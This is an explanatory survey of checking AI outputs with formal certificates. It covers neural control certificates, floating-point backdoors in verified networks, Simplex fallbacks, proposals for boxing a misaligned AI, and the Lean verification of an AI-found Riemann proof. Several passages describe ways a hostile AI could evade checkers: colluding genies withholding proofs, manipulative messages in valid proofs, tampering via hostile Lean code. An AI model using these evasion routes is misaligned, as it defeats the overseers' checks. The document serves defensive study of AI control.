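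For most systems, nobody knows a simple formula like 2 to the power *k*. A line of research that began with *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021) uses neural networks as certificates. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) extended it to tasks in which a system must reach a target without first entering an unsafe region.

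For a required probability *p*, the certificate is at most 1 on the starting states and at least 1/(1 − *p*) on the unsafe ones. If *p* is 99%, the unsafe states need a value of at least 100. The expected value must also fall by at least a fixed amount at each step until the system reaches the target. This stricter condition stops the system from running endlessly without reaching the target, since a quantity that is never negative cannot keep falling by a fixed amount for ever.

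The training works as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, produces an initial policy.
2. A *learner* trains a second network as the certificate, using a penalty for each sampled state that violates a condition. It adjusts the policy at the same time.
3. A *verifier* lays a grid over the space of states and tests the conditions across it.
4. If the test fails somewhere, the verifier adds the failing states to the learner's samples and makes the grid finer. The learner then trains again.
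5. If every test succeeds, the certificate is valid and the loop ends.

The certificate also has to hold between grid points, so the verifier computes a limit *K* on how fast the relevant quantities can change with distance. If every state is within τ of a grid point, a condition that holds at the grid points with a margin of *K* × τ holds everywhere. The trusted base includes the verifier and the equations that describe the system, but not the learner.

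Žikelić and colleagues certified success probabilities of 93.3% for a simple system with two state variables, 92.1% for balancing an inverted pendulum, and 90.4% for avoiding collisions. Training a certifiable policy is often easier than certifying an existing one. When the researchers started from badly trained policies and searched only for a certificate, they failed on all three tasks. When the learner could change the policy too, it reached 96.7% on the simple system and 80.9% on collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum.

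These probabilities are too low for most uses where safety matters, and higher ones need steeper certificates. For 99.9999%, the certificate has to rise from 1 at the start to a million at the unsafe states. A steep function has a large *K* and so needs a very fine grid. Badings, Koops and colleagues (*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, 2024) trained the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. They also found tighter limits on how fast the networks can change. With both improvements, they certified 99.9999% on four two-variable systems, taking under three minutes on average for each.

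### How large a system can be

Every state variable adds a dimension to the grid. With 100 points along each dimension, the grid has 10,000 points for two variables, 100 million for four, and 10^24 for twelve. Badings and colleagues reached 99.9999% on one three-variable system and 99.99% on another. With four variables, they reached 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten attempts.

Researchers have gone further with certificates that do not involve probability. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) took under ten minutes to train a policy for a quadrotor drone with ten state variables, together with a certificate that its flight paths converge. But the number of corner cases to check in each region doubles with every added variable. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz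 Neural Networks* (2026) presents a faster verifier for a related kind of certificate, but reports that the computation required grows rapidly with dimension and that very large systems remain an open problem.

Alavi and colleagues certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables in about 13 minutes. Their method relies on the system being *monotone*, which means that raising any variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. The highest corner of a region then gives the worst case for the whole region, much as four extreme values were enough for the water tank. A few thousand variables therefore require only a few thousand simulations. On a population model, two methods that apply more generally failed to finish within 12 hours once there were three variables, while the new method handled 100 variables in ten seconds.

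The method's speed depends on the system being monotone, which the method assumes. It accesses the system only through a simulator, so it could issue a false certificate for a system that is not monotone. Higher values must also be more dangerous, as with traffic density or drug concentration. Alavi and colleagues argue that requiring monotonicity is a mild restriction because other systems can be embedded in larger monotone ones.

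Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) proved in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that reinforcement learning can produce a certificate as a by-product. Many learning methods estimate a *value function*, which gives a policy's expected total reward from each state. If the reward is suitably designed and the policy meets its specification with probability 1, subtracting this function from a constant gives a valid certificate. The researchers tested the idea only on small grid worlds, where they could calculate the value function exactly, but a learned estimate would still need checking.

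### Rounding errors

A program that checks a logical proof compares symbols, which either match or do not, but one that checks a neural network does a lot of arithmetic. Computers normally do this arithmetic in *floating point*, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, so subtracting 16,777,216 from the result gives 0. The same calculation in the 64-bit format gives 1. The order of operations also matters, because subtracting before adding gives 1 in both formats.

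Such errors are tiny and would seldom make a verifier's result wrong by accident, but a generator that sets the network's weights can cause them deliberately. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard studied verifiers that test whether a network's answers stay the same when its input changes slightly. They found inputs that disproved one verifier's results for an existing network, and built networks for which another verifier gave wrong results. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that exploited rounding in the optimisation software that some verifiers rely on.

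A verifier can guard against these attacks by always rounding its limits outwards, so that the true value stays between them, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is not enough. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes the sum above. The neuron's output depends on the machine's arithmetic, so it works as a hidden switch. The network was right 98.11% of the time with the switch in one position and 0.11% of the time with it in the other. Three further versions had switches that depended on the order in which the machine adds numbers.

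Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups on the networks, and every one missed at least two of the switches. A verifier with perfect arithmetic would not solve the problem, because it would prove something about the ideal network, which computes a different function from the network that runs on a real machine. The researchers expect that a sound verifier would have to follow a particular machine's precision and order of operations exactly. This takes a great deal of computation when the hardware adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

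Logical proofs remove part of this weakness. When Cao and colleagues rechecked 19 certificates that earlier numerical methods had accepted, only 11 met the exact conditions. Four of the others had passed only within a numerical tolerance. The policies behind the rejected certificates may still be safe, but nobody had proved it. Even an exact proof describes a policy in ideal arithmetic, while the computer that runs the policy rounds its numbers. In the example of the point in the plane, the margin of 0.3 leaves ample room for rounding errors, but these errors could invalidate a certificate that has no margin.

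### Watching the certificate in use

A certificate can also fail because the world differs from the world model. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks for this while the policy runs. Even under a valid certificate, the value sometimes rises by chance, so a single rise does not show that the certificate has failed. The monitor therefore places imaginary bets that the value will rise more than the certificate allows. It starts with a wealth of 1 and could, for example, raise an alarm when its wealth reaches 100. If the certificate is valid, the bets do not make money on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

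In one example, a robot climbs a hill, and the world model predicts a one in four chance of slipping back at each step. Suppose the monitor multiplies its wealth by 1.3 after a slip and by 0.9 after a step forward. If the model is right, the wealth stays level on average. If the true chance of slipping is one half, the wealth typically grows by about 8% a step, and the alarm goes off after about 60 steps. By then the robot may have suffered the harm that the certificate was supposed to prevent, and the alarm is useful only if the system has a fallback.

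### Why rejection needs a fallback

In mathematics, rejecting a proof only leaves the theorem unproved, but a moving car keeps moving after a checker rejects its next action. Suppose a car is 70 metres from a wall and travelling at 20 metres per second, and every second the generator proposes holding that speed for another second. A naive checker accepts any proposal that avoids a crash in the next second, so it accepts at 70, 50 and 30 metres and rejects at 10. The checker has correctly judged whether each proposal would cause a crash within a second, but the car needs 40 metres to stop, so even if it brakes now it hits the wall at about 17 metres per second.

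A better checker accepts a proposal only if the car will still be able to stop afterwards. At 70 metres from the wall, it accepts because the car will have 50 metres left after the next second and needs 40 to stop. At 50 metres, it rejects because only 30 metres would be left. The car then brakes at once and stops 10 metres from the wall.

Engineers have used this design since the 1990s under the name *Simplex*. It combines an unverified advanced controller, a simple verified baseline controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as *recoverable* if the baseline controller, starting there, can keep the system in recoverable states forever. All recoverable states must also be safe. The set of recoverable states is thus an invariant of the baseline controller.

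If the proposed action is certain to lead to a recoverable state, the decision module accepts it. If not, the baseline controller acts, and by definition it also leads to a recoverable state. Either way the system is recoverable at the next step, so a system that starts in a recoverable state stays safe. This safety argument holds even if the advanced controller is faulty, hostile or silent. It requires the decision module to finish in time and the world model to cover whatever happens during the step. Without a baseline controller, rejecting an action does not keep the system safe, because nothing guarantees a safe action to replace it.

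The fallback can be crude. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that prevents fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is one fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the same structure for controllers built with large AI models, and stresses that the fallback does not need the abilities of the controller it replaces. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) even drops the requirement to verify the baseline controller, which provides the fallback, in advance. It relies on checks during operation. Its case studies include groups of F-16 aircraft under neural controllers that sometimes gave unsafe commands.

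In the original Simplex design, the baseline controller stays in charge once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added rules for returning control to a neural network and for retraining it after a mistake. The shield on the hot-water tank returns control after every action it overrides.

A fallback can also hide how weak a certificate is. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) tested a learned barrier on a simulated quadrotor flying among obstacles. The barrier met its mathematical condition on 99.1% of the test states near hovering, so strictly speaking it was not a certificate. With an extra check and an emergency brake, the quadrotor completed 576 flights without a collision, and these safeguards acted on 2 to 13% of steps. Without them, it collided on five flights. The paper acknowledges that the check and the brake were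 not certified either.

For a car or a drone that can hover, stopping is an obvious fallback. Other tasks have no state in which the system can safely wait. Phan and colleagues, for example, studied an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Withholding insulin prevents an overdose for the next few hours, but a patient who gets none for days becomes dangerously ill. The fallback therefore has to be a working treatment with its own proof of safety, and someone has to design it before the generator proposes anything.

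## How would it be used on an AI that may be misaligned?

Control engineers mostly guard against controllers that are faulty or badly trained. A *misaligned* AI, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, may also look for outputs that pass the check and still do harm. Since 2010, several researchers have proposed ways to get useful work from such a system while releasing only outputs that a checker has accepted.

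### Questions for a hostile genie

Two of the earliest proposals are posts on the forum LessWrong by Paul Christiano, who later became an AI alignment researcher. The first, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), proposes running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a program run while it and its results stay encrypted. A test program examines the encrypted result, and the owner decrypts a single bit that shows whether the result passed. The owner decrypts the result itself only if it passed.

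Christiano first suggested asking the AI to design a second AI that would be provably friendly to humans. One commenter objected that the proof techniques then being considered were meant to preserve the good intentions of trusted programmers while their AI rewrote itself, and could not show that a finished AI from a hostile source was friendly. Christiano replied that the hostile AI would find the proof, so people would only need a formal language for stating what friendliness is. He conceded that this might be as hard as the original problem. In a note added to the post, he recommended the box for problems with "a unique and verifiably correct answer".

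If the owner asks for the prime factors of a number in increasing order, the AI can only give the one correct list or fail. But a theorem has countless valid proofs, so an AI asked for a proof might choose one that contains a threat or a manipulative message. The second post, Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), tries to remove this choice.

Christiano imagines a bottled genie that hates humanity but cares even more about its own fate. The owner can either destroy it or free it into another world, where it can't harm people. The genie sends its answer to a filter, which shows the owner only whether the answer passed. The filter always gives its result after a fixed time, such as ten minutes, so the genie can't use the timing to send a signal.

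The owner can still obtain a whole proof by asking many genies one question each. The owner asks the first genie for a proof one symbol long, the second for a proof two symbols long, and so on until one succeeds. The owner then asks the next genie for a proof of that length beginning with 0. If it fails, the proof must begin with 1. Either way, the owner moves on to the second symbol. The result is the shortest proof that the genies could find, and the first in alphabetical order among those of its length, so no genie chose which proof the owner received.

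This takes far too many questions for a long proof, but Christiano describes a quicker method. The owner first finds the proof's length by repeated halving, which takes about 40 questions for lengths of up to a trillion symbols, because 2 to the power 40 is about a trillion. The owner then adds random conditions that each rule out about half of all possible proofs. If there are 1,000 valid proofs, ten conditions leave about one. The owner doesn't know how many valid proofs exist, but can find the right number of conditions with another 40 questions. The filter can then release the final answer in full, because only one answer can pass.

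All this assumes that the genies provide a proof when they can. A genie cannot fake a success, because the filter checks the proof itself. It can deceive only by withholding a proof, and the owner destroys any genie that fails to provide a valid one. So a genie that cares most about its own survival will hand over a proof whenever it has one.

Commenters replied that the genies could act together. Suppose the shortest valid proof has 1,000 symbols and is harmless, while one with 1,200 symbols contains a message that will manipulate its readers. If the genies withhold every shorter proof, a later genie can deliver the harmful one, and it will pass the filter. Christiano answered that some genies would have to sacrifice themselves for the others. To rule out such sacrifices, he would use an AI whose only goal was to have a reward button pressed before a punishment button.

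Critics objected that copies of an AI that reason alike might choose as a group even without communicating, and that an AI that took over the world might find a way to undo its punishment. The builder would also have to keep the AI's goal fixed while it improved itself, which one commenter thought might be the hardest part of making a friendly AI. Christiano came to agree that he could not prove what a rational agent would do in this situation, and later wrote that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

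The failure affects only which valid answer is chosen. The filter still rejects wrong answers, and the later proposals rely on that.

### Hardware that demands a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro divide building safe software into four steps: discovering the necessary knowledge and algorithms, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. AI may do all of these except writing the specification, which they want humans to do with AI help. AI may not write the proof checker. They do not try to influence the AI's incentives.

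The software that finally runs would usually be ordinary code rather than a neural network, because proponents of this approach consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify. A neural network would first learn the task. Then that network, or another AI that examines it, would express what the first network had learned as code.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to enforce the rule with hardware that will not operate without a proof. For example, terrorists who wanted to release an engineered virus would need an AI to design it, chips to run the AI, a machine to synthesise the DNA, and perhaps drones to spread it. Each of these would require its own proof of safety. The chips that check the proofs would erase their secret keys if anyone tampered with them.

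A LessWrong reviewer of their paper points out that developers have to run a new neural network to train it, before anyone has proved anything about it. Hardware that runs only proven code would therefore seem to rule out the networks that the plan depends on. The reviewer suggests that developers might have to prove that no information about the network can leave the training run except through the process that checks its safety.

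Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that no other approach can guarantee control. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof. They reason that, since a computer has only finitely many states, a safety property without a proof can fail in some way, and a powerful AI may find it. But a proof can exist and still be too long to find, so failing to find one does not show that a system is dangerous. The reviewer adds that the required property may be stricter than safety requires, in which case a system can violate it without causing harm.

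Progress on the last two steps has been quick. In November 2025, Tegmark reported that AI had written formally verified code in 82% of attempts in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These figures do not measure whether anyone can write the right specification.

### Grading the guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues group such proposals under the name *guaranteed safe AI*. A system qualifies if a verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that it meets a specification relative to a world model. The specification should express the risks society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution.

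They grade each of the three components by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 5: AI-written parts that people have audited | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
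| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier can measure, after a limited time, how much it has left uncovered, and a level 9 verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure. Level 9 is enough for formal proofs, since nobody has to read them.

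People are especially hard to model, because an accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to an AI with general abilities, and nobody could read it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe for each of them. The water-tank example treats the households' demand this way, as any amount between 0 and 0.5. This approach can be too restrictive, since a car that must be safe whatever any pedestrian does may never be allowed to move.

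Another proposal is to keep the AI that writes the proofs ignorant of the world. It would train only on mathematics and computer science, interact only with a theorem prover, and never learn to influence people. Approval of a system could also be temporary, since it is easier to verify a system for a short period than for an unlimited one. When the approval expired, the system would have to pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

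### The gatekeeper programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) turned these ideas into a funded programme. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first thesis, proposed a *gatekeeper* that would let an AI agent operate only within agreed limits. Existing AI models would help to build it in three ways:

- They would work with human experts on a world model and a specification that people could audit.
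- They would search for proofs and produce certificates for a checker that is itself formally verified.
- They would train a powerful model into a policy that is easier to verify.

One specification in the thesis limits the probability that the AI's actions injure someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Some policies would receive their certificates before use. Others would follow the Simplex design, which combines a backup policy with a fast verifier that checks decisions during operation.

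In the thesis, Dalrymple planned work on tools, machine learning and applications such as balancing an electricity grid. He also wanted to change what companies and governments thought possible. He used a simplified game-theoretic model to argue that rivals could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside such safeguards. They would have to believe that the work would take less than 15 years and bring in more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime.

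In November 2025, ARIA ended its search for a team to do the machine-learning part. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would probably arrive soon without it. He also thought that ARIA would more likely than not have selected nobody if the search had continued.

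*Safeguarded AI* (2026), the second thesis, by programme director Nora Ammann, describes the revised plan. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million to the tools. These were first intended for controlling physical systems, but now also cover software, hardware, cryptography and scientific models, and are meant for fleets of AI agents that produce far larger proofs than people could. A timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

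Neither reason for the change is evidence that a gatekeeper cannot work. The second thesis still includes Simplex-style physical systems, but as one application among several.

For a misaligned AI, the most important change may be in the kind of model that writes the proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues imagined a specialist that knew little beyond mathematics, while ARIA now expects to rely on general-purpose models, which know a great deal about people and computers. Ammann writes that the approach should work without people having to trust these models blindly. But even a sound checker cannot make a misaligned model look for a proof, and Ammann says that how much the models help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She lists as an open question whether the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

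### Four differences

| Proposal | What the AI submits | Who writes the specification | What acceptance releases | What happens on rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | An answer, such as a proof | The person asking | One bit, or the only answer that can pass | The owner learns of the failure and destroys the AI |
| Tegmark and Omohundro | A program with a proof | People, with AI help | The program, which may now run | The hardware refuses to run it |
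| Dalrymple and colleagues | An AI system or a single output, with a guarantee | People, ideally through public deliberation, with AI help | The system or output, perhaps for a limited time | A backup system takes over if the AI was in control |
| Dalrymple | A policy or decision with a certificate | Experts and affected groups, with AI help | Operation within the agreed limits | Error messages in development, a backup policy in operation |
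| Ammann | Software, designs, models or controllers with certificates | Teams of people and AI agents | The verified product | Counterexamples for the next attempt, and a backup controller in some physical systems |

The later proposals release much more of the AI's output than Christiano's, which releases only a single "yes". That leaves the AI almost no room to add anything, while a program or policy has thousands of details that the specification may not cover. Christiano's genie also gets no second attempt after a failure, whereas ARIA's tools would return counterexamples or error messages. These help an honest generator correct its work, but they also give a hostile one information about the checker.

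Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the specification were public, regulators and outsiders could debate it, and rivals could check each other's certificates without much trust in each other. They compare this with nuclear treaties, some of which succeeded partly because each side could verify what the other was doing.

### Who can write the world model?

No program can test whether the specification captures what people want, or whether the world model is accurate, as conclusively as a checker can test a proof against the specification. If an AI writes the specification or the world model, people need some other reason to trust what it wrote.

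Commenters on the LessWrong review thought this left most of the problem unsolved. One asked for a mathematical function that takes the colours of the million or so pixels in a picture and gives the probability that it shows a dog. The best anyone can do is train a neural network to recognise dogs, and then the network is the specification. A rule against helping terrorists spread viruses would also need definitions of "terrorist", "virus" and "help".

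Another commenter described a pair of AIs. The first turns the sentence "no-one can fly this plane into a building" into a formal mathematical specification, and the second writes the flight software and proves that it meets the specification. The checker removes the need to trust the second AI. But the first could produce a specification too complicated for anyone to read, so nobody would know whether it allowed the crash.

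In reply, Omohundro agreed that choosing the rules is "not at all trivial" and said it should be one of humanity's main activities for the next decade. But he believes coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes. Software already has general rules, such as never accessing memory out of bounds. Biohazard laboratories have detailed safety rules for people, and the first step would be to write rules like these in a form computers can check.

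DNA synthesis shows the limits of this reply. Dalrymple and colleagues consider it one of the easier goals to build a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list, which requires little biology, but the list would not include new pathogens. They also propose an AI that verifies that the risk of harmful uses of *any* sequence stays below a set limit, which requires a model of how molecules cause disease. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* likens the biology needed for such models to a thousand years of progress, and says that about 40% of human RNA is unknown. AI may shorten the wait considerably, but people would then have to audit a model that an AI had discovered.

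*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes the objection more general. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules, and even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about the real world.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount, though the guarantee may then be too weak to be useful. Second, they argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world can be modelled well enough. But people may be unable to read the AI's model, and a safety proof has to cover every route to an attacker's goal, while the attacker has to understand only one. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about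 the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not make them more likely to be true.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could model the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem entirely by hand, so they suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases in which two candidate specifications give different verdicts. People can use such a case even if it comes from a hostile AI, because they can check it by running both specifications on it. But if the AI reports that it found no such case, they learn nothing, because it may have withheld one.

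People therefore have to do the auditing. Ammann acknowledges that trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. Part of ARIA's programme develops tools that flag unusual cases and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can review the work of many AI agents.

Cybersecurity avoids some of the difficulty because people designed the computers that the model has to describe. In HACMS, an earlier American research programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. An untrusted AI could write more software of this kind and prove it correct. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports such work, but not as a substitute for research on AI safety.

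## Does it work for proofs too long for anyone to read?

ARIA expects AI agents to produce far larger proofs than people could, so nobody will be able to read them. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released such a proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI system, Claude. He released it only as Lean code, without a paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a prose version ran past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of the argument himself. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, it has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, or *modules*. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take 201 days.

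The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function takes complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and its *zeros* are the inputs for which its value is 0. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find. Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part ½. If true, this would give the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

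One day after the release, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, although nobody had read the proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

### How Lean divides the work

Lean treats every statement as a type and every proof as an expression of that type, much as Necula and Lee did for packet filters. For example, the proof of "if *P* and *Q* are true, then *Q* and *P* are true" is a function that takes a pair containing a proof of *P* and a proof of *Q*, and returns them in the opposite order. To check the proof, a program works out the type of the result, "*Q* and *P*", and compares it with the statement. If the function returned the pair unchanged, the type would be "*P* and *Q*", and the check would fail.

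These expressions, called *proof terms*, soon become too long to write by hand, so people write shorter source code. Often a line of source only names a *tactic*, a program that searches for the next part of the proof term. Lean's front end, a large program, runs the tactics and assembles the terms. It then passes each finished term to the kernel, a much smaller program that checks every step against fixed rules. An error in the front end can make a proof fail but can't make a sound kernel accept a wrong one. Maier notes that some of Alpöge's code uses tactics that skip the front end's usual checks, which leaves only the kernel to catch errors.

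Source code is also dangerous because a Lean file can define its own tactics. Compiling someone's proof therefore means running their programs, and a hostile author could use these to try to tamper with the computer that does the checking. The tool lean4export writes out every declaration (a definition, an axiom, or a theorem with its proof term) as plain data, which other programs can check without running any of the author's code.

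Anyone can write a proof checker. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete checker for the current version of Lean other than the official one. It could check all of Mathlib and ran 20 to 50% slower than the official checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean's developers recommend using several checkers in the hope that a bug in one will be absent from the others.

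### Four questions about AI-written Lean

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out how to judge a claim that Lean has checked a theorem, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His advice was meant particularly for code written by AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises it as four questions:

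1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the stated theorem?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

Only people can answer the first question. Here they had little to read, because Mathlib already contained a two-line definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The hypothesis is that if the zeta function is 0 at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. Experts in Lean and in number theory had examined the definition before Alpöge used it.

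Alpöge's code also proves four other theorems. One restates the hypothesis, and three extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* (2026) counts 19 lines for all the statements, or 24 with the list of axioms. Anyone who has read those lines and trusts Mathlib's definitions of the terms in them knows what the other 17 million lines are supposed to prove. Stating some other theorems takes thousands of lines of new definitions.

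Answering the second question mostly requires a large computer. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and obtained the same export.

### Comparing the statements

The third question is needed because the code could keep the name "RiemannHypothesis" but attach it to an easier statement, or change the definition of the zeta function somewhere in 175,187 files. The final theorem would look right, and the kernel would accept a valid proof of a different statement.

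A tool called Comparator tests for this. Its user supplies a short *challenge* file, which states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. The submitted proof is the *solution*. According to Comparator's page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, the tool works as follows:

1. It compiles the challenge in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the result.
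2. It does the same with the solution.
3. It confirms that every declaration used in the challenge's statements is identical in the solution. This includes the basic declarations to which the kernel gives a special meaning.
4. It confirms that the proofs use only permitted axioms.
5. It passes the solution's declarations to the kernel, which checks them all again.

Comparator never loads the solution's code. That code runs only in the sandbox during step 2, and everything afterwards uses exported data. If Comparator imported the solution like an ordinary Lean library, the solution's code could interfere with the comparison. Lean users in the *Zulip Chat Archive* mention that a solution might tamper with the challenge file. Reservoir lists what a user must assume, including that the sandbox has no holes and that the kernel is correct. If a second kernel is switched on, only one of the two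 needs to be correct.

For the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, Comparator and a comparison mode in a newer checker called con-leche, confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's.

Sutherland recorded this and other checks at MIT on the day of the release, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He confirmed that the compiled Mathlib files were identical, byte for byte, to the official ones. The five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one lets a proof choose an element from any collection that isn't empty, and one concerns grouping related objects and treating each group as a single object. The list of axioms matters because Lean lets an author add new ones. Someone could declare the Riemann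 hypothesis itself an axiom and "prove" it in one line, and the kernel would accept this. The list also shows whether a proof leaves a step blank, because Lean records an axiom when that happens.

### Running the kernels

By 22:05 UTC on the day of the release, Sutherland had these results:

| Checker | What it read | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Compiled modules, one by one | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about an hour and a half after compilation |
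| nanoda, written in Rust | The whole export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, written in Lean | The whole export | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, Carneiro's checker | Compiled modules, one by one | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished at about 21:55 UTC |
| Lean's official kernel, in two versions | The whole export | Still running | Uses a single thread |

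Carneiro's checker at first stopped on five modules because they exceeded its step limit, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Raising it was harmless because the limit affects only how long the checker runs, not which steps it allows. Older copies of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, declined the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A checker that declines a proof has found no error in it, and a newer version of con-leche accepted this one.

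Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, repeated the main checks using Alpöge's original files and reported the results in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All the modules compiled, the axioms were the same three, the official kernel accepted every module, and nanoda accepted the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on.

The Lean and Mathlib communities list the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export by 21 November, but Maier reports that its runs on the export were still unfinished the next morning. This discrepancy matters little because the official kernel had already accepted every module separately. The other kernels' checks matter more because Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had shown that Lean 4.33.1, the version used to build the proof, had a bug that made it accept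 a false proof. Con-leche and con-ron also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent.

Maier adds that someone later rebuilt the code in a sandbox without network access and got an identical export, which closed a gap left on the first day. The gap was limited because a sound checker makes tampering with the proof harmless, as in proof-carrying code. Hostile code could do damage only by reaching the checker or the challenge file.

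These runs, like Sun's tests with a real solver, used a valid proof, so they could not show whether the kernels would also accept an invalid one. The reasons to think the kernels are sound are their small size, their independent origins and, for two of them, proofs about the kernels themselves.

### What people did and what machines did

Alpöge steered the search but credits Claude with the decisive idea. Claude also played a large part in the formal proof. Programs then compiled the code, compared the statements and checked the steps. People read the definitions, decided which checks to run, and interpreted results such as "declined".

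AI also helped with the checking. Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision. Lean checks that proof, as it did for the eBPF checker Keel. But an agent that runs a sound checker could still report a false result. The best protection is that other people can repeat the run. Sutherland published the export with digital fingerprints of his files, Rubinstein published his scripts, and others rebuilt the proof themselves.

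Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems with about 76,000 lines in 794 modules, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein ran Comparator on it with six kernels, and all of them accepted it within five hours. His computers did not allow Comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result. The text of the theorem statements is unchanged, but the two proofs use different versions of Mathlib, and Sutherland found small differences among the lower-level definitions. He has not formally proved that these definitions are equivalent.

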